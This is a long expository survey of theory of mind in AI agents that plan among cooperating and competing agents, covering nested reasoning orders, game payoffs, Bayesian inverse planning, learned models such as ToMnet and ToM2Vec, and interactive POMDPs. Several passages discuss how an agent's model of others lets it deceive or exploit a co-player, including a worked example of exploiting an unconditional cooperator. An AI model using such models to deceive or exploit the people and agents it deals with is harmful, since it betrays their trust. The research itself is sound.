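# Theory of mind in AI agents that plan among cooperating and competing agents

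## What theory of mind means for an agent that plans

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. Psychologists first used the term for apes and children, and computer scientists now use it for AI agents, which are programs that observe a situation and choose actions to pursue a goal. An agent acting alone only needs to know how its world works. An agent with co-players, which are the other agents in the interaction, whether partners or rivals, also needs some idea of what they will do, and this depends on what they believe and want.

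Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in a study of a chimpanzee, Sarah. They called a set of inferences about minds a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences yield predictions about behaviour. Sarah watched videotapes of a person struggling to get at some bananas, then picked one of two photographs, only one of which showed a solution. She was right in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had grasped what the person wanted, but they conceded that this experiment alone could not rule out simpler explanations. Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and completed it, or picked what she would have done in the same predicament, and a machine could use either shortcut too.

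A false belief makes a cleaner test. In the version psychologists use with children, a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Most children under four say the box, because they base their prediction on where they know the marble is instead of on what Sally believes. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a household robot, which must recognise its user's mistaken belief about a cup and a drawer before it can help to find the cup.

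For a program, a belief is usually just a set of probabilities, such as a 50% chance that the co-player will pick rock. This definition doesn't require the machine to have experiences. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) criticizes the field for building many partial models without rigorously defining theory of mind, and proposes that an agent with no evidence about a stranger should start by simulating the stranger with its own reasoning. This is a sensible way to begin, but it goes wrong where the stranger differs from the agent.

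### Orders of theory of mind

The order of theory of mind is the depth of nested reasoning. An agent of order 0 treats others as part of the environment and predicts them, if at all, from their past behaviour. An agent of order 1 attributes beliefs and goals to others but models them as order 0, so it assumes that they do not reason about its own mind. An agent of order 2 models others as order 1, so it allows that they may be predicting it. In general, an agent of order k models others as order k − 1. Authors start counting at different points, so an order given without a definition can mislead.

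In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) programmed agents with different orders of theory of mind to play rock-paper-scissors. If the co-player has mostly played paper, the order-0 agent expects more paper and plays scissors. If the order-1 agent has mostly played paper itself, it expects the co-player to answer with scissors, so it plays rock. The order-2 agent expects an order-1 co-player that has mostly played paper to foresee scissors and switch to rock, so it plays paper.

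Across four competitive games, agents with first- and second-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents of lower order, while a third order added little. People do not go much deeper either; Premack and Woodruff put the human comfort limit at about four levels of embedding. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) point out in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* that order k best suits a co-player of order k − 1, but may do worse against a simpler one because it overestimates the co-player. Their agents therefore keep checking which order best fits the behaviour they observe, and drop to a lower one when that predicts better.

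In the same simulations, theory of mind brought little benefit when the agents negotiated repeatedly in an identical situation, since an order-0 agent could learn from experience which offers succeed. Theory of mind was more useful when the situation changed every round. An order-0 agent could then learn very little from past offers, but an agent that knew what the others wanted could still work out what they would do in a new situation.

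### Cooperation, competition and mixed motives

How an agent should use such predictions depends on whether its interests agree with those of its co-players. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation among AI agents, divides interactions into three kinds. In a purely cooperative setting, whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the rest, as with warehouse robots that fill the same orders. In a purely competitive setting, such as rock-paper-scissors, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, families who fish from the same lake all want the stock to last, but each would also like a bigger catch. Nearly all dealings between people are mixed-motive.

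The standard miniature of a mixed-motive setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the co-player's:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

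A best response is the action or plan that earns the most given what the co-players do. If the co-player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the co-player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defection is therefore the best response in both cases. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to cooperation alone would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to defection would rise from 3 to 5. The only equilibrium therefore leaves both agents with 1 when both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two researchers in early 1950 had a pair of colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row to find out whether real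 people end up at that equilibrium.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can find its best response without knowing anything about the other player, but in rock-paper-scissors the best response depends entirely on what the agent predicts the other player will do. The only Nash equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose at random with equal probabilities. Playing this way guarantees an average score of zero against any opponent, but an agent with a good model of a predictable opponent can score higher.

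These troubles do not disappear when agents want nearly the same thing. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. Each agent earns points equal to that lower level, plus a bonus of 4 for having chosen it, which they split if they tie. When both choose 7, both earn 9. But an agent that drops to 6 earns 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and they keep undercutting each other until quality reaches zero. Although both agents care mostly about quality, their small conflict over the bonus makes this the only equilibrium, in which each earns 2 and the service is worthless to the people who wanted it.

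### Planning, and what the planner cannot see

Planning is choosing actions for their later consequences. One of the games in the 2013 simulations clearly shows why agents need to plan. Each player holds five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and both play one token per round, with the higher token winning. An agent that opens with its 5 cannot lose the first round, but it has to play the other four rounds with a weaker hand.

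To compare a reward now with one later, planners commonly use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. A reward of 10 that arrives in twenty steps is worth about 8.2 today if γ is 0.99, and only 1.2 if γ is 0.9. The value of an action a in a situation s is then

value(a, s) = Σ p(b) × [payoff(s, a, b) + γ × best value available in the next situation],

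where the sum runs over every action b that the co-player might take, and p(b) is the probability that the agent gives to it. De Weerd and colleagues use this rule without the γ, in games of at most five rounds. In one round of rock-paper-scissors there is no next situation, so the sum is short: if the agent expects rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, playing paper is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, while rock and scissors are both worth less than zero. Theory of mind enters through p(b). Everything else in the formula may be perfect, and a bad guess about the co-player will still produce a bad plan.

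Most planners also work under partial observability, meaning that their observations reveal only part of the situation. The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions, the observations, how actions change the state, and how likely each observation is in each state. Since the agent cannot see the state, it plans from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and revises that belief as observations come in. Looking before acting therefore has value, which the agent must weigh against the time or effort it takes.

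Other agents' minds are always partly hidden. In the 2022 negotiation game, every player could see the whole board and everyone's resources and goals, but not how deeply the others were reasoning.

### Why a co-player is not like the weather

A co-player watches what an agent does, infers what it will do next, and acts on that inference. Weather is also uncertain and partly hidden, but rain does not depend on the forecast, and forecasters do well without modeling beliefs. Liu and colleagues formalize this distinction. In a physical world model, the next state depends on the present state and on physical actions. In a mental world model, it also depends on the actions of other agents, which depend on what those agents have observed and remember.

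Other agents observe and respond to what a planning agent does, so it has to consider how its own actions will change their behaviour. Suppose an order-0 agent notices that its co-player favours paper and starts playing scissors every time. Its statistics were accurate when it collected them, but a co-player of order 1 will learn to expect scissors and play rock, which makes the agent's forecast wrong. The agent could anticipate this change, but the co-player could anticipate that in turn, and there is no obvious place to stop. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the extreme case of two programs that each begin by running the other's code to see what it will do, and so never finish. Limiting theory of mind to a finite order ends the regress, but may end it at the wrong level.

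All this matters more over a longer horizon (the number of steps over which the plan's consequences count), because one early action may shape dozens of later ones. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the co-player has no chance to react. In a repeated one, defecting against a cooperator gains the agent 2 points immediately, but the later loss depends on how the defection changes the co-player's beliefs. If the co-player defects from then on, the agent can get at most 1 point in each later round, when it could have got 3. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ.

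Errors also compound over the course of a plan. If an agent's forecasts of its co-player are right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the forecasts in a plan that depends on ten of them will all be correct about 35% of the time. The errors may well not be independent, since one surprising reply can lead to situations for which the agent has no good model.

### Why mixed motives are the hard case for safety

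When agents have mixed motives, the knowledge that lets an agent help a co-player also lets it exploit that co-player, so the co-player cannot be sure which to expect. This uncertainty does not arise in purely cooperative settings, where agents can use better knowledge of each other only to help, or in purely competitive ones, where both sides expect to be outwitted and can guard against it.

In the negotiation game of de Weerd and colleagues, two rivals each propose a trade to a third player, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. In one example, an order-0 agent rates two offers as equally good because each would earn it 70 points and its experience suggests the same chance of acceptance. It doesn't know that the responder would lose 10 points from the first offer, and so refuse it, but gain 55 from the second. An order-1 agent does know this. With that order-0 agent as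 its rival, it can offer the responder 55 points and earn 75 itself, or offer her 60 and earn 70. The 55-point offer risks a tie and fails a quarter of the time, so it earns the agent 56.25 points on average, and the agent does better with the more generous offer. Without a rival, the agent knows just as much about the responder, but its incentive reverses. She accepts any offer that leaves her better off, so the agent's best choice is whichever of those offers earns it the most, even if she gains almost nothing.

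An agent can use deeper theory of mind to cooperate or to deceive. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017), in *Negotiating with other minds*, found that when negotiating parties did not know each other's goals, first-order theory of mind helped only a little, while second-order helped a great deal because it let agents reason about how to communicate their interests. An agent that can work out what its offers reveal can also work out how to make them mislead, though it may not do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* separates the capability to deceive from the propensity to deceive, and lists theory of mind among the properties that matter for safety without claiming that it is desirable.

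Building friendly agents is a difficult solution to rely on, because developers can make money from agents that bargain hard and resist exploitation, as the Cooperative AI Foundation observes, and because the case of the service with two almost aligned providers suggests that agents would have to be almost completely friendly. Keeping agents ignorant of each other doesn't solve the problem either. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports 160 negotiations between agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The agents were fluent and cooperative and almost always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the value available to the two sides together, and in 76.6% of deals they missed the one issue on which both sides wanted exactly the same thing. When the experimenters froze the transcripts and changed one factor at a time, an agent's estimate of its partner's preferences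 shifted with the agent's own stake, although nothing about the partner had changed.

So agents need models of each other, but those models can cause harm. How can an agent infer beliefs and goals from behaviour alone, and how can it account for the reactions of a co-player who may also be learning and predicting? Do language model agents use what they know about others when they plan? When can agents coordinate without exchanging messages, and when does that coordination harm outsiders? What goes wrong when an agent models others too poorly, models them well enough to deceive them, or sees a strategy in behaviour that has none? And how should an agent act when it cannot tell whether its model of another mind is mistaken?

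## Inferring what another agent believes and wants

An agent cannot observe a co-player's goals or beliefs, but it can infer them from the co-player's actions by asking which goals and beliefs would make those actions sensible. This is called inverse planning because ordinary planning goes from goals and beliefs to actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another. Cuzzolin describes this Bayesian approach as the mainstream way for machines to handle uncertainty about other minds.

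The observer first lists the possible combinations of a goal g and a belief b, and gives each a prior probability, which is its probability before any evidence comes in. It then works out how likely each combination would be to produce the action a that it has just seen. Finally, it multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule:

P(g, b | a) = P(a | g, b) × P(g, b) / Σ P(a | g′, b′) × P(g′, b′),

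where the sum runs over every combination on the list. The result is a probability distribution over goals and beliefs, which serves as the prior when the next action arrives.

The term P(a | g, b), called the likelihood, requires a theory of how agents choose. The simplest theory is that they always take the best action, but then a single slip by the co-player would rule out its true goal for good. Most models instead assume that agents choose better actions more often, and the usual formula for this is the softmax rule:

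P(a | g, b) = exp(β × Q(a, g, b)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, g, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. Q is how good an action is for an agent with that goal, judged by its own beliefs. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives an example in which Ali chooses a bar with probability proportional to exp(quality − distance from work). If two bars are equally good and one is two units closer to his work, he is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the closer one. When Zoe runs into him at a bar, she can reason backwards from this rule to conclude that he probably works nearby.

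### A worked example

Suppose a seller displays products A and B on separate stands and thinks a buyer is equally likely to prefer either. The seller knows from experience that buyers who prefer A visit A first with probability 0.8, and that buyers who prefer B visit A first with probability 0.3. The buyer walks to A. The seller multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 to get 0.40 for "prefers A", and 0.5 by 0.3 to get 0.15 for "prefers B". These sum to 0.55, so the probability that the buyer prefers A is now 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.73. If the buyer returns another day and goes to A first again, the same calculation starting from 0.73 gives 0.88.

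The second visit counts as full evidence only if it is independent of the first. A buyer who returns to A to collect a forgotten umbrella gives the seller no new information about what the buyer wants. The seller's likelihoods are also wrong if the buyer is faking interest in B to get a better price on A.

The result also depends on β. If the figures of 0.8 and 0.3 come from a softmax rule with β = 1, then doubling β changes them to 0.94 and 0.16, and one visit to A raises the probability to 0.86. A seller who assumes that buyers choose more carefully is therefore almost as confident after one visit as after two under the original assumption.

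### Where the inference breaks

Different combinations of belief and goal can explain the same action. For example, a buyer who goes to A first may prefer B but think it has sold out. Suppose that 20% of buyers believe this, whatever they prefer, and that these buyers never change their minds and go to A first with probability 0.95. One visit to A now raises the probability of "prefers A" only to 0.66, and two visits raise it to 0.73. Further visits never raise it above about 0.75, because the seller would also see a long run of visits to A from a buyer who thinks B has sold out.

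Knowing what another agent could see helps an observer infer what it believes and wants. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes an agent that starts within sight of an open Chinese restaurant. It walks on until it can see whether the Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the walk suggests that the agent likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second, but if it was open, the same walk suggests no clear preference.

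A second problem is that the true type of co-player may be missing from the list, and Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the types on it. Say the buyer has no preference and visits each stand first half the time. After twenty days, with ten first visits to each stand, the seller will be 94% sure that the buyer prefers B, because 0.3 fits an even split slightly better than 0.8 does. If the even split continues, the seller will be more than 99% sure after forty days, so more evidence will have strengthened a false belief.

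A wrong list of types can still give good predictions. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) points out that an agent plans with the whole weighted mix of types, which is equivalent to a single type. In the example, a seller who gave 40% to "prefers A" and 60% to "prefers B" would predict a visit to A half the time, which is exactly right for the buyer with no preference. But Bayes' rule moves the seller away from that mix as the visits accumulate.

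A longer list makes it less likely that the truth is missing, but the computation required grows quickly. If a pedestrian may believe each of 24 places to be open or closed, there are about 16.8 million possible beliefs, even before counting possible goals. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) checks every combination of goal and belief, which is feasible because the puzzle is small. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose a few alternatives that suit the context, and evaluates only those. This takes much less computation, but it works only if the language model proposes the right alternatives.

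The assumption of rationality may also fail. The softmax formula gives the same probabilities if β and every value of Q change sign, so a buyer who wants A and chooses well behaves just like one who wants to avoid A and reliably chooses badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that simplicity can't settle which explanation is right, even though most people would call the first one simpler. We can infer what an agent wants from its behaviour only if we assume something about how it chooses. Even in less extreme cases, *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that people choose with limited information, mental capacity and time, and that the usual models do not properly account for this.

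### Machine Theory of Mind: learning the model from examples

Inverse planning requires a person to specify the possible goals and beliefs and the rule that connects them to actions. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network to predict agents' behavior from examples. In their system, ToMnet, a character network turns recordings of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers that captures what kind of agent it is. A mental-state network turns the current episode so far into a second list. A prediction network then combines both lists with the current scene to predict the agent's next action and which object it will take. The system is trained to predict accurately, without anyone specifying what the numbers should mean.

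The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. In the harder experiments they were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some could see a 5-by-5 area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned from 120 of these agents and predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. It also sorted the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the right and those that followed walls on the left, a difference its designers had not noticed.

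Rabinowitz and colleagues then built a version of the Sally-Anne test. An agent saw its favourite object but had to visit another square before taking it. While it was there, the objects sometimes swapped places, either within its view or outside it. ToMnet received the whole grid as input, so it had to distinguish the information it had from what the agent could see. It correctly predicted that an agent that had not seen the swap would head for the object's old location.

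This evidence that ToMnet represented beliefs is inconclusive. ToMnet did not learn a sharp boundary at the edge of the agent's view, and a rough rule that distant changes matter less would produce much the same predictions. Better evidence comes from a population of agents with different fields of view. ToMnet had to work out from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and it predicted that the more short-sighted agents would be more prone to false beliefs. To make it report beliefs explicitly, the researchers had to train it on labels taken from the agents' own networks, and nobody has such labels for people.

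### Structured models and theory-of-mind tokens

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tried to keep the flexibility of a learned network while making its estimates of beliefs and desires readable. They simulated pedestrians who move among 24 places, such as classrooms and places to eat. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network receives ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and the current path so far. It estimates desires mainly from the earlier trips, and beliefs by comparing these with the recent ones, since someone who stops going to a favourite café may think it has closed. The last stage of the network predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path, so a researcher can change a belief estimate by hand and see how the prediction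 changes.

The network trained on 2,040 trips by 15 simulated pedestrians, labelled with their true beliefs and desires. The strongest baseline was a Bayesian model with the pedestrians' movement rule built in, which was to take nearly the shortest path. Halfway through a trip, the network picked the right destination out of 24 in 36.3% of cases and the Bayesian model in 34.8%. Given the whole path, the network reached 55.6% and the Bayesian model 93.1%. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the network averages over all the steps of the path, which reduces the weight of the last one. Still, 55.6% is a poor result, because the whole path includes the destination.

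The structure did help with unfamiliar beliefs. Given the whole path, the network scored 51.9% on patterns of closed places that were absent from training, against 43.6% for a network with the same labels but no restriction on its last stage. But its belief estimates were weak. On the places that pedestrians wrongly thought were closed, they scored only 33% on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Removing beliefs from the network changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's destination as "believed closed" halfway through the trip, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points on average, or 2.4 points for new pedestrians. Changing the desires had a much larger effect, so the network is better evidence that machines can learn an agent's desires than that they can learn its beliefs.

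*ToM2Vec* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and deliberately makes the agent's representation of its partner unreadable. Language models normally reason in words, and a sentence about a partner tends to commit the model to one guess. ToM2Vec has the model first produce ten lists of numbers, called continuous tokens, which can in principle represent several possibilities at once. During training, the partner writes out its reasoning, the system compresses this into ten such tokens, and the agent learns to produce similar ones from what it can observe itself. After training, the agent generates its ten tokens without access to the partner's reasoning, then decides what to do. The training includes no reward for doing well at the task.

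The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen and score points by delivering soups. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Average scores over three kitchens were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 94.7 |
| Prompt to think about the partner | 96.4 |
| Training to describe the partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Best other method | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 |
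| Access to the partner's actual intentions | 117.7 |

ToM2Vec therefore improved results about half as much as telling the agent what its partner intended. It also helped with partners not seen in training, adding 17.3 points on average with GPT-5.4 and 8.3 with Gemma-4. In a negotiation game, the share of successful deals rose from 62% to 71%, but with only 100 negotiations the increase was not statistically significant.

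To test whether the tokens describe the partner, which a better score alone doesn't prove, Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the agent multiple-choice questions with six options. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 62.3% on questions about what the partner was trying to do, and from 41.7% to 52.3% on questions about what the partner thought the agent was trying to do. In another test, they placed a partner halfway between the onions and the dishes. As the partner walked towards the dishes, the agent's tokens made reasoning about fetching a dish more probable and reasoning about onions less probable, as Bayes' rule would require.

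### Prompted language models

The easiest method is to describe the situation to a language model and ask it what the other agent believes or wants. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four models a list of possible goals and some of the steps in an agent's plan, in tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They compared the models with a conventional program that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many of them the agent has taken. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the method rated most likely.

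The program was correct in 44.8% of cases when 10% of the steps were visible and in 98.8% when all of them were. GPT-OSS, a model with openly available weights, rose from 67.3% to 96.9%. It led early partly because it named 4.9 goals on average, while the program named 1.3. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the tests, rose from 47.3% to 78.5%. The older GPT-4o was correct in about 44% of cases with 10% of the steps and 45% with all of them, and did worse in between. This suggests that it was guessing from general knowledge about which goals are common. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5, often returned no usable answer.

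Language models seem to do better when they do not have to weigh the evidence themselves. Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how likely each move would be under each of 20 possible preferences, then combined the estimates using inverse planning. For the closed Japanese restaurant, this method gave the right preference a probability of 48.4%. When GPT-4o judged the preferences directly, it gave 1.2%, below the 5% that an even split would give. Smaller models tended to gain more from this method. Newer models may need less help than these old ones, but *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) still divides the work this way, for a robot that builds something with a person whose view of the target the robot cannot see. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible goal and compares these predictions with what the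 person did. The robot then uses the results as likelihoods to update its belief about the goal.

### Data, transparency and unfamiliar agents

Explicit Bayesian models need the least data. The one in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* has no parameters fitted to human behaviour, but researchers have to write the model themselves. Learned networks can need enormous amounts of data. Mao and colleagues cite a calculation that ToMnet used 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby, who would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn the same way. A more ordinary classifier in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) learned from 300,000 action sequences to tell 30 recipes apart, and was right 86.8% of the time. ToM2Vec trained on only about 4,000 game states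 for Overcooked, but it started from a language model and needed the partner's private reasoning. Prompted language models need no new examples, because they have already learned much about people and tasks from text.

The Bayesian models are also more transparent, since anyone can inspect the list of hypotheses and see which assumption produced a strange conclusion. The network of Doering and colleagues is partly transparent because its beliefs can be read, but they are of limited use because they are often wrong and hardly affect its predictions. ToM2Vec's tokens can only be studied indirectly, by asking questions or changing the input. Prompted models explain themselves in plain language, but Gusmão and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations regularly contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that none of the possible goals mentioned a certain block, when several did. Because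 the prompt put the scores before the reasons, the reasons could not have guided the scores, and the opposite order might work better.

How well a model predicts unfamiliar agents depends on how they differ from the agents it was designed for or trained on. The Bayesian model in the pedestrian study scored 94.4% on new patterns of belief when it had the whole path, because the pedestrians still took nearly the shortest route. It would have had much more trouble with people who prefer scenic routes. ToMnet predicted new individuals well if they came from the kind of population it had trained on, and less well otherwise. Language models are trained on a far wider range of behaviour, which helps when evidence is scarce, but GPT-4o's results show that a model may infer an agent's goal hardly any better from all of the agent's actions than from a small part of them.

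## Planning through another agent's reactions

Suppose an agent expects to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same co-player, who has cooperated in every round so far. The payoffs are as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 against 0 when only one defects. The discount factor is 0.9. An order-0 agent assumes this cooperation is a fixed habit, so it expects 5 points per round from defecting, for a discounted total of 5 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.9² + … = 50. Always cooperating would bring only 30, so the agent defects.

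But the co-player may be playing tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 14. Always cooperating would have earned it 30. The agent's data and arithmetic were fine, but its forecast was 36 points too high because it left out the co-player's reaction. This omission would matter less to an impatient agent, because always defecting beats always cooperating even against tit-for-tat when the discount factor is below 0.5.

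As long as the agent cooperates, it can't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation, however long it watches. Both co-players behave identically, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If p is the probability of tit-for-tat and the only alternative is an unconditional cooperator, always defecting has an expected value of 14p + 50(1 − p). Always cooperating is worth 30 against either co-player, so it is better when p is above about 0.56.

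The agent can also test its co-player by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second, when it sees whether the co-player retaliates. From the third round on, it cooperates with a co-player that retaliated and defects against one that did not. Against tit-for-tat it earns 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 29.3. Against an unconditional cooperator it earns 5, then 3, then 5 in every later round, for a discounted total of 48.2.

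| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 32 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Test, then adapt | 29.3 | 48.2 | 38.75 |

Against tit-for-tat, an agent that runs the test scores only 0.7 points less than one that always cooperates, so the test is worth running unless the agent is more than 96% sure that the co-player will retaliate. However, an agent that finds an unconditional cooperator goes on to exploit it. The cooperator's total falls from 30 to 2.7, and their combined total falls from 60 to 50.9. The agent does not take these losses into account because it considers only its own payoff.

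The agent's losses from the test are also small only if it has the right list of possible co-players. Some co-players may never forgive a defection. Against one of those, the agent would earn 5 in the first round and then nothing for as long as it stuck to its plan of cooperating with a co-player that retaliates.

### Interactive POMDPs

Tit-for-tat needs to remember only one move. Many co-players also have beliefs that change with what they observe, and an agent has to track those changes to predict what they will do. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP to do this. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent is uncertain only about the state of the world, and other agents appear as random noise in how the world changes. The extended version, called an interactive POMDP, adds uncertainty about the co-player by using interactive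 states, each of which combines a state of the world, s, with a model of the co-player, m.

An agent's model of a co-player may be a simple rule such as tit-for-tat. The agent may instead model the co-player as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally, and predict its action by solving the co-player's own planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither observe nor directly change each other's minds, so an agent can influence a co-player's beliefs only by changing something the co-player then observes.

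After the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, it revises its belief as follows:

new belief(s′, m′) ∝ Σ belief(s, m) × P(b | m) × P(s′ | s, a, b) × P(o | s′, a, b) × P(m′ | m, a, b, s′).

The sum runs over every earlier state s, every earlier model m and every action b the co-player might have taken. The sign ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. From left to right, the factors represent what the agent believed before, what a co-player with model m would do, how the world would change, how likely the agent's own observation would then be, and how the co-player's mind would change. The last factor is the hardest to compute because the agent has to work out how the co-player would revise its beliefs after each observation the co-player might have made, so one belief update contains many others.

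The value of a belief is the best that the agent can expect from it:

value(belief) = max over a of [Σ belief(s, m) × P(b | m) × payoff(s, a, b) + γ × Σ P(o | a, belief) × value(new belief after a and o)].

The first sum is the expected immediate payoff. The second runs over the observations the agent might receive, each of which would lead to a different new belief.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the method with a game in which one of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. An agent can open a door, or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. With one move left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl is not enough, but two growls from the same side make it 97% sure.

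A co-player now joins the agent at the same two doors. Its choices never affect the agent's payoff directly, but whenever either of them opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each can also hear the other's door creak, with 90% accuracy. Suppose the agent knows that the co-player has no idea where the tiger is. It infers that the co-player will listen. It listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. It is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. The co-player probably heard a growl from the same side, so the agent puts the probability that the co-player thinks the tiger is on the left at 0.745 (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15).

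The agent uses such estimates to decide how far to trust an old growl. In a three-step version, where the agent at first knows nothing about the co-player's beliefs, it can work out after one growl and no creak that the co-player will listen again with probability 0.966. An order-0 agent that treats the co-player as noise has to assume 0.8 throughout. After a creak, the agent can infer that the tiger has probably moved and that the co-player now knows too little to open a door in the next two steps. In a one-step game, modelling the co-player brings no benefit. With two steps, the agent gains from knowing how many moves the co-player has left, and from three steps on it also gains from tracking the co-player's beliefs.

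This method looks for a best response to what the co-player will probably do, rather than for a Nash equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give two reasons for this choice: a game may have many equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't specify how to respond to a co-player that departs from it. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has both problems. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is an equilibrium for both agents to always defect, and also for both to play tit-for-tat.

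If the co-player also models the agent, the layers of belief can continue forever, and a program can only approximate them. An agent able to predict every possible co-player would also have to predict those that were predicting it, which leads to a contradiction much like the one that prevents any program from deciding, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore start with order-0 agents, which have beliefs only about the world, and add one order at a time up to a chosen limit. The calculation then always ends in ordinary POMDPs, but the agent cannot correctly model a co-player that reasons at least as deeply as it does, which leaves it open to manipulation.

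### Immediate and gradual effects

*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) divides the value of an action into two parts. The immediate effect is the change in the agent's current reward, given what the co-player is already about to do. The gradual effect is the change in the agent's later rewards caused by the co-player's response. The action changes what the co-player believes about the agent, the new belief changes the co-player's strategy, and the new strategy changes what the agent earns.

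A single defection against tit-for-tat has an immediate effect of +2, because the agent gets 5 points instead of 3. Its gradual effect is −2.7, because the agent gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, and the discount factor reduces that loss by a tenth. The sum is −0.7, the points the agent lost by running the test. Tit-for-tat has no beliefs, so here the action changes the co-player's next move directly. Against an unconditional cooperator, the gradual effect is zero, so exploiting it yields a net gain.

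Alon and colleagues study these effects in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. An order-1 receiver considers three kinds of order-0 sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after a refusal, up to different limits. Refusing always means giving up the current offer, so the receiver should do it only if the sender will respond by offering more. In the simulations, a receiver that inferred from the first offers that the sender would respond to refusals kept refusing until the offers stopped improving. A receiver that believed the sender was random had no reason to refuse any offer.

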